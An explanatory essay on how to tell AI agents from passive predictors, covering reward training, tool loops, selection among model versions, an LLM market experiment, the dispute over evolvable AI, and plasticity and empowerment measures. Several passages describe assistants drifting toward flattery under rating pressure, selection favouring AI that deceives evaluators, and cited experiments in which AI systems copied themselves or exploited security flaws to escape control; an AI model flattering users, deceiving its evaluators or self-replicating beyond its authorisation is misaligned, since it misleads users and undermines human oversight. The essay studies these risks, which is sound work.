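# Agency and adaptation in AI systems, and how to tell an agent from a passive predictor

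## What predictors, policies and agents are

An agent is a system that acts on its environment in pursuit of some end, as a self-driving car does. A passive predictor is a system whose outputs depend only on how well they match the thing predicted, not on what they bring about. Common examples are programs that read handwritten digits or work out the shape of a protein. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, remark that people do not usually call such programs agents, since they only predict and sort. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify because their training starts with predicting text, yet companies now sell them as agents that write software or operate a web browser with little supervision.

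*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) states that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. Industry tends to apply the term to any language model that can use tools, while philosophers and biologists usually require more, such as beliefs and desires that cause the system's actions, or goals that are in some sense its own.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, trace the gap to two definitions by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. The "weak" definition covers software that runs independently, communicates, reacts to what it perceives and takes the initiative in pursuing a goal. The "strong" one adds knowledge, belief, intention, obligation and emotion. AI researchers kept the weak definition, and some are careful to explain what they mean by it. For example, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025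 AI Agent Index*, call thirty commercial products "agentic" but add in a footnote that the word is shorthand for computational processes and implies no human-like intentions.

### How a model learns to predict

A model is a program that turns an input into an output. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Large models have billions of weights, which are learned in training rather than written by hand.

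Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. If a network predicts a noon temperature of 14 °C and the thermometer later shows 17 °C, the squared error, a common loss, is 3² = 9. The training procedure calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next example. For leading general-purpose models, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

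Language models begin with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one, which the computer stores as an integer. The model receives the opening of some existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that really does come next, the loss at that point is −log₂ *p*. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/8 costs three, and complete confidence in the right token costs nothing. For a text of *n* tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and a model with weights *w*, the loss is the average over all positions:

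L(w) = −(1/n) · Σₜ log₂ p_w(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The text in this formula existed before training began. Changing *w* changes the model's probabilities but not the text, so no output can lower the loss by making something happen.

Engineers call using a trained network inference. The network's weights are normally frozen, meaning they no longer change after training. The network is then a fixed function, but its outputs still vary because its inputs do. To generate a paragraph with a language model, the surrounding software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the same function again, repeating this a few hundred times.

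### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning uses a reward, a score for what the system does, in place of a measure of error against a known answer. The thing that training adjusts is a policy: the rule that takes what a system has observed to what it does next. The system observes, acts, observes what follows and acts again, and training shifts the weights so as to raise the total reward that the system can expect over a run:

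J(w) = E_w[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

The *w* under the E indicates that the average is over the runs that the policy itself tends to produce, unlike in next-token prediction, which trains on text that already exists. Changing the weights changes the policy's actions, which changes the observations and rewards that follow. A sacrifice in chess can therefore score well because of the position it leads to ten moves later.

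A policy can be simple or complicated, and it need not come from reward. A thermostat has a policy that an engineer wired in. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a network that maps a board position to a move. *Agents and Devices* (2018) points out that this network can play at a high level even without searching ahead. A language model also has a policy if its tokens count as actions.

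Developers of current language models normally use both methods. They first train the model on text, then reward outputs that human judges prefer or that pass an objective check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Calling a chatbot a next-token predictor therefore describes the form of its output accurately but leaves out the reward training that also shaped its weights.

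### The tool loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool loop is software that carries out the model's outputs as actions and feeds the results back to it as input. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this loop works in Codex, OpenAI's programming product.

The software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the user's computer and then the request itself, such as adding a diagram to a project's documentation. The model then produces tokens, which sometimes form a tool call, such as a command to print the contents of a file. The software runs the command, adds the command and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead,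 which can be after hundreds of tool calls.

Each Codex request is stateless, meaning it doesn't rely on a stored record of the conversation. The prompt contains the history and grows as the session continues. Once the prompt passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there. So the "memory" of a Codex session is in the input, and an hour of work doesn't change the model's weights.

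### Five examples

A stream carries stones against the mouth of a drainpipe. Small ones wash through and big ones roll past, until a rock that happens to fit lodges in the opening. The flow stops and the water upstream rises. Nobody put the rock there, and nothing inside it changes, but its shape explains why it stays, and its staying has effects. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also used a stone as a test case for agency, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes up his puzzle with a rock that rolls down a hill. The drainpipe example differs from the hill example because many stones reach the pipe and only one remains.

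A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than a set point, say 20 °C, and off when it is warmer. The heating warms the room, which changes the thermostat's reading, so its outputs affect its later inputs. *Agents and Devices* gives two descriptions of the thermostat, about equal in length. It can be described as a reactive device that starts heating if the temperature is below the set point, or as an agent that makes sure the temperature stays close to the set point.

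The weather-forecasting model is a neural network trained on decades of measurements. Given the current atmospheric temperatures, pressures and winds at the points of a grid, it estimates their values six hours later. Training reduced the difference between such estimates and the measurements later recorded. To make a ten-day forecast, the operators run the model forty times, feeding each estimate back in as if it were a measurement. This is a kind of loop, but it runs entirely inside the computer and uses no new measurements.

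The next example is a language model that produces one continuation. The prompt describes a fault in a program and asks for a repair. The model writes a few paragraphs with some corrected code, and the run ends. If the correction is wrong, the model gets no feedback. The faulty program stays as it was until a person changes it.

The last example is the same language model, with the same weights and the same request, run in a tool loop. This time the first output is a command to run the program's tests. The tests fail, and the error message goes into the prompt. The next output opens a file, a later one edits it, and the tests fail again in a different place. After three hours and hundreds of commands, the tests pass, and the program on the disk has changed.

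### Why identical weights make the question hard

The model in the loop handles only tokens at each step, but that doesn't show it is merely a text predictor. A chess program does only arithmetic at each step, and that doesn't settle whether the program as a whole pursues a win. Nor does changing files show that the model is an agent, since a ten-line script that renames files every night changes them too.

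The two examples have the same weights, and therefore the same training, including any rewards used in it. Under an account that defines agency by how a system was produced, the model must be classified the same way in both, whereas looking at how each system affects its surroundings and what it receives back can distinguish them. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) separately profile ChatGPT-3.5, a chat-only system, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The comparison is useful, but those systems differ in both weights and tools, so it is unclear how much of any difference comes from the loop, a doubt that holding the weights fixed removes.

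Researchers disagree about what the word "agent" refers to. Bolin applies it to the software that runs the tools and queries the model. For Bengio and colleagues, an AI agent is the model together with its tools and the code that connects them. Casper and colleagues catalogue whole systems and exclude language models on their own. None of these choices is wrong, but each draws the system's boundary in a different place. Abel and colleagues hold that every judgment about agency depends on prior choices of this kind, which they call a reference frame, or frame for short. These choices include where to draw the boundary and what standard to use for deciding whether a system genuinely has a goal.

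### Three questions

Whether a system adapts depends on how we define adaptation, because a situation can affect what happens or what lasts in different ways. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature according to a fixed rule. The commands in the tool loop change after an error message, while the weights stay the same. The rock does not change at all, but it is the one stone out of many that stayed.

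Some definitions of agency require very little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The same textbook sorts agents into grades, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example of a very simple one. A robot taxi that scores possible routes by time, cost and comfort and picks the best belongs to a more advanced grade. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also begins with a weak definition, under which any goal is valid for any agent, and notes that stronger definitions require the goal to be intrinsic to the agent, for example by being in its own interest. Under those stronger definitions, a system pursuing a request that a user typed in may not qualify as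 an agent, even if it works on the request for hours.

Watching what a system does can make it seem more or less like an agent than it is. A thermostat and a person with a hand on the heating switch can leave the same temperature record. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that outside constraints can also keep a system from doing what it has the capacity to do. For example, a language model without tools cannot repair a program on someone's disk, but this failure is poor evidence of what it would do with tools. An observer may therefore have to interfere as well as watch. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes changing what a system's actions lead to and seeing whether its behaviour changes in response.

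## What it means to respond to adaptive pressure

"Adaptive pressure" has no settled technical meaning in AI research. Biologists write about selection pressure and economists about competitive pressure, while engineers usually name the objective they train a system on. A working definition that covers all three is any feature of a system's situation that makes some behaviours do better than others and so affects which behaviours persist.

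Applying the definition means identifying what varies, what makes some variants do better, and what retains the result. At the drainpipe, the stones vary in shape, the opening stops only a stone that fits it, and the force of the water holds that stone in place. When engineers train a neural network, the weights vary, some values give a lower loss than others, and the saved weights retain the result. If one of these parts is missing, the pressure has no lasting effect. For example, users may prefer the more polite of two assistants, but their preference changes nothing if they cannot switch and the company never asks them.

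The biologist Richard Lewontin set out similar conditions for natural selection in 1970: variation, heredity and differential propagation, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. Retention is a looser requirement than heredity, because a note in a file can retain a result without anything reproducing.

### Being selected and changing in response to results

Selection is a process outside a system that keeps, copies or discards the system, or versions of it, according to results. The rock in the drainpipe is a product of selection, but selection did not change the rock itself. A child who touches a hot stove and avoids it afterwards has changed her own behaviour in response to a result. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* draws the same contrast in biology, where evolution works slowly through variation across generations, while learning quickly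 transforms an individual within its lifetime. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* also separates the two, treating evolution as adaptation of a population, and neural learning and artificial immune systems as adaptation of an individual.

Records of behaviour often don't show whether a system changed or the mix of systems in use did. Suppose a company's assistant praised 30% of users' drafts in January and 50% in June. The assistant may have changed, or the company may have run several versions and withdrawn the blunt ones, which would raise the average without changing any version.

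### One change on five timescales

An assistant can become more flattering in several ways, which differ in how long the change lasts and where it is stored.

The quickest kind of response is a reaction within a single task. A user pastes in a short story and mentions that she has worked on it for three years and feels nervous. The model replies warmly, but without that remark it would have listed the story's faults. Only the input differs between the two cases, and the policy is the same, as when a thermostat turns on the heat because the room is colder. No earlier reply had done better or worse than another, so the model is responding to the situation but not yet to adaptive pressure.

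In-context adaptation is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its current input, with the weights unchanged. For example, a user might thank the model for praise and argue with its criticism. Twenty messages later, the input includes the user's reactions to the model's earlier replies, and the new replies have become more flattering. The change is stored in the text of the conversation, so a new conversation starts without it.

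Stored memory extends the change beyond one conversation. The software saves a note that this user likes encouragement and adds it to her later prompts. The flattery then lasts for months, though only for her, and deleting the note ends it.

A weight update affects every user. If a company trains the model on user ratings as a reward, flattering replies become more likely in all conversations, as has happened to at least one commercial chatbot. Engineers, not the model, carry out this update by running a training procedure.

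Selection can also supply the training data for weight updates. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model access to a simulated network of computers and had it write code to free up storage space. Their software kept only the attempts that gained space and, after about 4,500 examples, trained the model on them. In the lineage trained on all the accumulated data, the average gain per run rose from 3.7 to 17.0 gigabytes after one round of training. It peaked at 28.7 gigabytes in the seventh version and was 23.8 in the thirteenth.

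Dodgson and colleagues' claim that this system learns without any reward is hard to accept as stated. The prompt told the model to find space, and attempts stayed only if they produced a measured gain in space. A reward of one for a gain and zero for anything else would have sorted the attempts the same way.

The slowest process is selection among models by developers and customers. Suppose that a flattering version and a blunt version of an assistant start with 1,000 customers each. In every round, 90% of the flattering version's customers renew and 80% of the blunt version's do. After ten rounds:

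flattering: 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 349 customers

blunt: 1,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 107 customers

The flattering version now has 349 of 456 customers, or about 76%. Both versions still have the weights they started with and would answer any prompt as they did before the first round. But someone who looked only at the assistants in use would find that they had become more flattering.

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, separates the two sources of such a shift. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that fits this example:

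change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*) after selection

Here *z* is the trait, *f* is the renewal rate, *f̄* is its average, and *z*′ is the trait in the next round. The first term, the covariance between the renewal rate and the trait, gives the effect of selection. The second gives the change within each line.

Suppose the two versions start with equal shares, and the flattering one praises 60% of drafts and the blunt one 20%, for an average of 40%. After one round, the flattering version's share rises to 52.9% and the average to 41.2%. The selection term accounts for all of this 1.2-point rise. If engineers also retrained both versions between rounds to praise three percentage points fewer drafts, the average would fall to 38.2%, even though customers still favoured flattery. The second term would be the same size whether engineers, copying errors or the assistant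 itself had made the change, so the equation cannot show that a system adapted itself.

### Ashby, Zadeh and Di Paolo on adaptation

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *Design for a Brain* (1952), called behaviour adaptive if it keeps a system's essential variables within limits. For an animal, these are quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay in range for it to survive.

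Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show how this could happen without a plan. It had four connected units, each with a needle whose movement affected the others. When a needle strayed too far from the middle, a stepping switch in its unit moved to another electrical setting, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches kept stepping until they reached settings that returned the needles to the middle and kept them there. Each switch had 25 positions, so the machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations to search.

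Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ultrastable system has a fast loop in which it and its surroundings affect each other, and a slower loop that changes the fast loop's settings whenever an essential variable leaves its range. An ordinary thermostat has only the fast loop, so one that is wired backwards keeps heating a warm room. An ultrastable thermostat would try other wirings until the temperature stayed in range. The homeostat's search is a kind of selection among settings rather than versions, but it happens inside the machine and changes how the machine behaves afterwards.

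This suggests asking what the essential variable is in the case of the flattering assistant, and which system it belongs to. If a company watches its renewal rate and tries new instructions for the assistant whenever the rate drops below 85%, the company and the assistant together are roughly ultrastable. The model on its own is not, since nothing inside it responds to the renewal rate.

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh left mechanism out altogether. In a short note of 1963, "On the Definition of Adaptivity", he defined adaptivity by performance across a range of conditions. Let Γ be a set of conditions, P(γ) the system's performance under condition γ, and W the set of performances that count as acceptable. The system is adaptive with respect to Γ and W if

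P(γ) ∈ W for every γ in Γ

A thermostat may be adaptive if Γ contains outdoor temperatures from −10 to 15 °C and W requires a room between 18 and 22 °C, yet fail at −40 °C because the boiler is too weak. An assistant with frozen weights that pleases every kind of customer also qualifies, even if it never learns anything. So does the rock in the drainpipe, if Γ contains only gentle currents and W requires only that the rock stay put. A claim that a system is adaptive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies Γ and W, both of which the observer chooses.

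In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that autopoiesis, or self-production, is not enough. A living cell is autopoietic because it makes its own parts, but this only distinguishes living from dead. It does not explain how things can go better or worse for a system that is still alive. Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity, the capacity, in some circumstances, to distinguish tendencies that lead towards the limit of survival from those that lead away from it, and to act so that the first kind turn into the second. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it starves fits this description. The homeostat fits badly, because its switches step only after a needle has passed the limit, and then at random.

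A cleaning robot that returns to its charger at 15% battery comes closer to responding to adaptive pressure. It acts before its battery runs out, but a designer chose the threshold, and the robot does not produce its own parts. Whether these differences matter is open to dispute. *Self-Concern Across Scales* grants that AI systems neither age nor die, and that engineers who simulate evolution choose the measure of fitness. It still maintains that tying intelligence to adaptation places no biological requirements on a machine.

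Ashby and Di Paolo both require the system to do something about its own condition, whereas Zadeh requires only that it perform acceptably, for whatever reason.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

Selection and learning can also work together across generations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses one mathematical model to compare three ways they can do this. Each individual in a population takes action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. The environment rewards *a* with probability *p* and *b* the rest of the time. Only individuals that chose the rewarded action have offspring.

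One might expect a lineage to do best by always taking the action that succeeds more often, but it would die out the first time the other action succeeded. Long-run growth is highest when *f* = *p*, so that the lineage divides its members in the same proportion as the odds. Any other *f* costs it growth in each generation:

R = p · ln(p/f) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With *p* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.5, the loss is about 0.082, or roughly 8% less growth per generation. With *f* = 0.6, it is about 0.022, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. The speed of adaptation is how fast this loss shrinks.

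Under Darwinian change, every lineage keeps the *f* it inherited, and the population adapts only because better-matched lineages grow faster. Adaptation can take arbitrarily long if good lineages are rare at the start. Under Lamarckian change, individuals also learn during their lives and pass on what they learned. Under agent-directed change, individuals decide how many variants of themselves to try, generate and test them, and keep the best. Lo and Zhao prove that, when learning is effective enough, agent-directed change is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian change the slowest.

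The flattering assistant can change in each of these ways. The change is Darwinian if two fixed versions compete for renewals, and Lamarckian if the company trains each version on its users' ratings and builds the next from the updated weights. An assistant that drafted ten revisions of its own instructions, tried them on simulated users and adopted the highest-scoring one would be directing its own change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which programming agents rewrite their own code, already works similarly.

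A directed search can still pursue the wrong target. Lo and Zhao show that if the evaluation is wrong, the measured score keeps improving while the true loss never disappears, and trying more variants brings the wrong behaviour sooner. If an assistant's makers want useful advice but it tests its revisions against user ratings, searching harder would lead it to flattery faster. The result is a theorem about a population with two possible actions, without data from real systems. It depends on little that is specific to the model, though, because any search that keeps what scores best inherits the errors in the score.

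Harris models AI systems that design their successors. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, but do not control what the programs design. Fitness, the amount of computing power received, need not rise, because each program can design a successor weaker than itself. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. He also finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, evolution favours both. He therefore suggests allocating resources by performance on objective tasks, which makes it harder for an assistant to succeed by impressing its judges.

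### Evolution in a simulated market

Most work on AI evolution has been theoretical, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same weights. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the input. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

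Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors and asked the model to rewrite that survivor's prompt with some variation. No agent learned the payment rule, received feedback or carried a memory from one round to the next.

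Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Without this condition, they could have mistaken a drift in the rewriting for the effect of selection. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 → 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 → 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
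| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The token market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed there. Models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so prompts that made them write less also led to fewer correct answers. One surviving prompt told the agent that it was "a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs in this market, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

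Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise is not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. They attribute the final accuracy in both markets and the lower token use in the token market to selection, but not the higher token use in the accuracy market.

An agent in the accuracy market breaks even at 80% correct, so the final populations were comfortably profitable. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. Selection had moved agents a long way toward that level, but they still averaged 160 tokens at the end, a loss of 60 units a round.

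The experiment tested only one model and one kind of sum, and the agents did not trade or communicate. Pilgrim and colleagues describe it as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. It shows that selection can change what a population of language-model agents does while their weights stay the same, and that it can also spread a trait that was not assigned a price. In the same way, customers who choose an assistant for its pleasant manner may end up with one that is right less often.

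### The dispute over evolvable AI

An open dispute began in 2026 over how close such selection is to escaping human control. In *Evolvable AI*, published that April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that current research may soon produce AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

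In Tierra, a digital ecosystem built by the ecologist Tom Ray, small programs copied themselves with errors and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied faster spread first. Parasites, which needed other programs to reproduce, appeared next, followed by hyper-parasites and forms of immunity, none of which Ray had designed.

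Müller and colleagues do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers bred cattle for traits such as milk production, which have no bearing on whether people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may weaken control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect barrier to reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to get past it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

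The philosopher Maarten Boudry, with Simon Friederich, had already argued against part of this view in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They agreed that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. But they disputed the claim, which they attributed to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, that competition between AI companies already amounts to that kind of evolution.

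Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* applies the same argument to *Evolvable AI*, and he later condensed it into a letter to the journal, "Domesticated, not feral". He argues that AI is a domesticated species because companies, customers and regulators reward obedient and helpful systems. In his view, having many selectors with different tastes does not make selection blind, since thousands of farmers also bred medieval crops without a common plan. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on programming tests that its human designers chose. Boudry adds that decades of selection for playing strength have not made chess computers harder to control. That example is weak evidence about general-purpose systems, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an assistant in a tool loop can run commands on a computer.

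Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders of complex AI can test only outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare and catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability to self-copy, but argue that the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They conclude that governments should act before the danger is certain because so much is at stake.

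In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders never needed to understand the inner workings of dogs, and that excessive precaution also does harm, such as the deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. On agency, he argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, while a deployed language model has no such stake because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

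That is true of one copy in one conversation, but it is too strong a claim about a line of versions. In the renewals example, the flattering version spreads because it flatters. Boudry could fairly reply that people are still doing the selecting, and that the same holds for the simulated token market, where researchers wrote the rules. But that market bred agents that gave wrong answers, which nobody there wanted. In domestication, people have the power to select, but they may still get traits they never chose.

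Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that both sides accept that AI could be dangerous before it matches human intelligence. They disagree mainly about how firmly people control the copying. Dependence on people does not in itself prevent evolution. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel compares AI to parasites, which reproduce using machinery their host built, and argues that a trait or a pattern of weights gets copied, not necessarily a whole model.

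Dependence on people can favour helpful behaviour in AI systems. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that sometimes fail together and need people to restore them. If people restore mainly the helpful ones, selection can favour helping even though it is otherwise a disadvantage. This effect disappears if people judge helpfulness too inaccurately or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how evolvable a deployment is, including the software around the model. Without such measurements, the two sides rely largely on analogies with dogs, crops and viruses.

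### Whether selection alone makes an agent

Selection alone does not make something an agent. The rock in the drainpipe shows this, and so do the arithmetic agents, which look much more like agents. An arithmetic agent that survived to round 25 had no information about the market and did nothing to stay in it. If the researchers had reversed the payment rule, it would have kept giving the same kind of answer until bankruptcy removed it.

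The agent might instead be the population, since Pilgrim and colleagues describe a collective process of optimisation that operates above the individual. The population, together with the program that removes and copies its members, changes in response to results, somewhat as the homeostat changed its settings. This doesn't settle whether it also pursues an end, and treating the whole market as an agent would not make any single assistant in it an agent.

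Selection can produce agents, since it produced human beings. But a person counts as an agent because of what she can do, and an exact copy of her assembled by accident could do the same things.

A history of selection is therefore a reason to look for agency, but we have to examine the system itself to see whether the results of its actions reach it and whether it then acts differently. Plasticity, the influence of a system's observations on its later actions, measures part of this. Given the same conversations, the flattering assistant's plasticity stays the same as its share of customers grows from half to 76%.

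## Plasticity and empowerment: influence in both directions

Plasticity is the influence of a system's observations on its later actions. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) pair it with empowerment, the influence of a system's actions on its later observations. They speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. In a blog post with the same title, Abel (2025) explains that a system that cannot adapt only acts on its environment, and one that cannot steer what happens only takes in observations.

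The proposal requires only a finite set of possible observations, a finite set of possible actions, and the probability of each given what came before. It does not involve beliefs, bodies or goals.

### Measuring influence in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because "heads" is usually the right guess.

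Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two things influences the other. Suppose a thermostat's heater has broken, but the thermostat still switches "on" at every cold reading and "off" at every warm one. If cold and warm readings are equally likely and arrive at random, the mutual information between the switching and the readings is 1 bit per step, even though the switching has no effect on the readings.

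Directed information separates the two directions by using the order of events. The engineer James Massey introduced it in 1990, building on Hans Marko's theory of two-way communication from 1973:

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the X signals so far reduce uncertainty about the current Y, beyond what Y's past explains. With the broken heater, the directed information is 1 bit per step from readings to switching and zero from switching to readings.

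### Empowerment from Klyubin to Capdepuy

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They took a sequence of *n* actions and the observation that follows, and asked how much information the actions could carry into that observation at most:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

The maximum runs over every way of choosing the action sequence, including at random. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, empowerment is zero if actions have no effect, and log₂ N bits if they give perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes. A car with a full tank therefore has more empowerment than the same car with an empty one.

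Klyubin and his co-authors considered only open-loop sequences, which the system fixes in advance and does not change as observations come in. Philippe Capdepuy removed this restriction in his doctoral thesis of 2011. He let each action depend on earlier observations, which meant replacing mutual information with directed information, since otherwise the measure would count the observations' influence on the actions as well:

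E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ → O₁, …, Oₙ)

Capdepuy also distinguished potential empowerment, the maximum information flow over all available policies, from actual empowerment, the flow under the policy the system follows. The maximising policy need not resemble anything the system does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the closed-loop version to people, describes that policy as a way to score a situation, not a model of what the person will do.

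Abel and colleagues define plasticity by reversing the arrow:

P = I(O₁, …, Oₙ → A₁, …, Aₙ)

A generalised form of directed information applies to any two windows of time, so it can measure, for example, how much Monday's observations influence Friday's actions. It conditions on everything before the windows, so that a shared earlier cause is not counted as influence between them. Plasticity has a potential form too, which takes the maximum over a set of environments.

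### A thermostat in three rooms

The simplest case is a thermostat that receives a new reading at each step, which is equally likely to be cold or warm whatever the heating does. If the thermostat always responds correctly, its plasticity is 1 bit per step. If it responds wrongly 10% of the time, its plasticity is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits per step. If it always outputs "on", its plasticity is zero.

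In a second room, the heating mostly works. After the thermostat outputs "on", the next reading is warm 90% of the time, and after "off" it is cold 90% of the time. In a third room, the heating always works. The table gives the results per step.

| Room and device | Plasticity | Actual empowerment | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random readings, no errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random readings, 10% errors | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
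| Random readings, always "on" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heating works 90% of the time, no errors | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Heating works 90% of the time, 10% errors | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Heating always works, no errors | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, both values are zero even though the thermostat has complete control of the room. Its readings alternate between warm and cold, and its switching alternates too, so there is no uncertainty for either to reduce. Abel and colleagues prove that a deterministic environment, one without randomness, always gives zero plasticity. By the same reasoning, a system that follows a fixed rule without randomness always has zero actual empowerment. Its past observations already determine its actions, so the actions add no further information about what comes next.

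On the actual reading, then, the error-free thermostat in the second room is not an agent, but a faulty one is. The same problem arises for the language model in the tool loop. If the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, the model's actual empowerment falls to zero, even if the model repairs the program with the same commands.

Potential empowerment avoids this result, but it depends on the connection between system and environment, not on the system's own rule. For example, a device could have one button that controls the heating and two that do nothing. It presses one dead button when the room is cold and the other when it is warm, and never presses the heating button. It has plasticity and potential empowerment, so it passes the test without ever affecting the room. Abel and colleagues do not say which version their criterion uses, and each leads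 to at least one conclusion that is hard to accept.

### Conservation, the mirror and the tension

Massey and a co-author proved in 2005 that the two directions of influence add up to the whole:

I(A ; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

When actions come first, the second term includes only observations from earlier steps. All the information shared by a system's actions and observations is therefore either empowerment or plasticity. Abel and colleagues extend this conservation law to any window of time.

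An agent and its environment are both functions from a history of signals to the probabilities of the next signal, and each one's outputs are the other's inputs. So an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play poker. A larger pile of chips gives Alice more possible bets, which increases her empowerment and also how much her play can influence Bob's.

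This mirror result follows directly from the definitions, and it is a problem for the proposed criterion. Whenever a system has both quantities above zero, so does its environment, so if the faulty thermostat is an agent, the room is one too. The symmetry is reasonable for two poker players, since both are agents, but a definition of agency should probably distinguish a thermostat from the air around it.

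The main theorem sets a limit on the sum. Take a window with N_O observations and N_A actions, and let |O| and |A| be the numbers of possible observations and actions. Then

P + E ≤ m, where m = min{N_O · log₂|O|, N_A · log₂|A|}

The proof starts from the conservation law, under which the sum equals the mutual information between actions and observations, given what came before. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either side, and entropy is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. Abel and colleagues write the window lengths as *b* − *a* and *d* − *c*, which is one too few when a window includes both its first and last steps. Taken literally, their formula would allow no influence in a single step.

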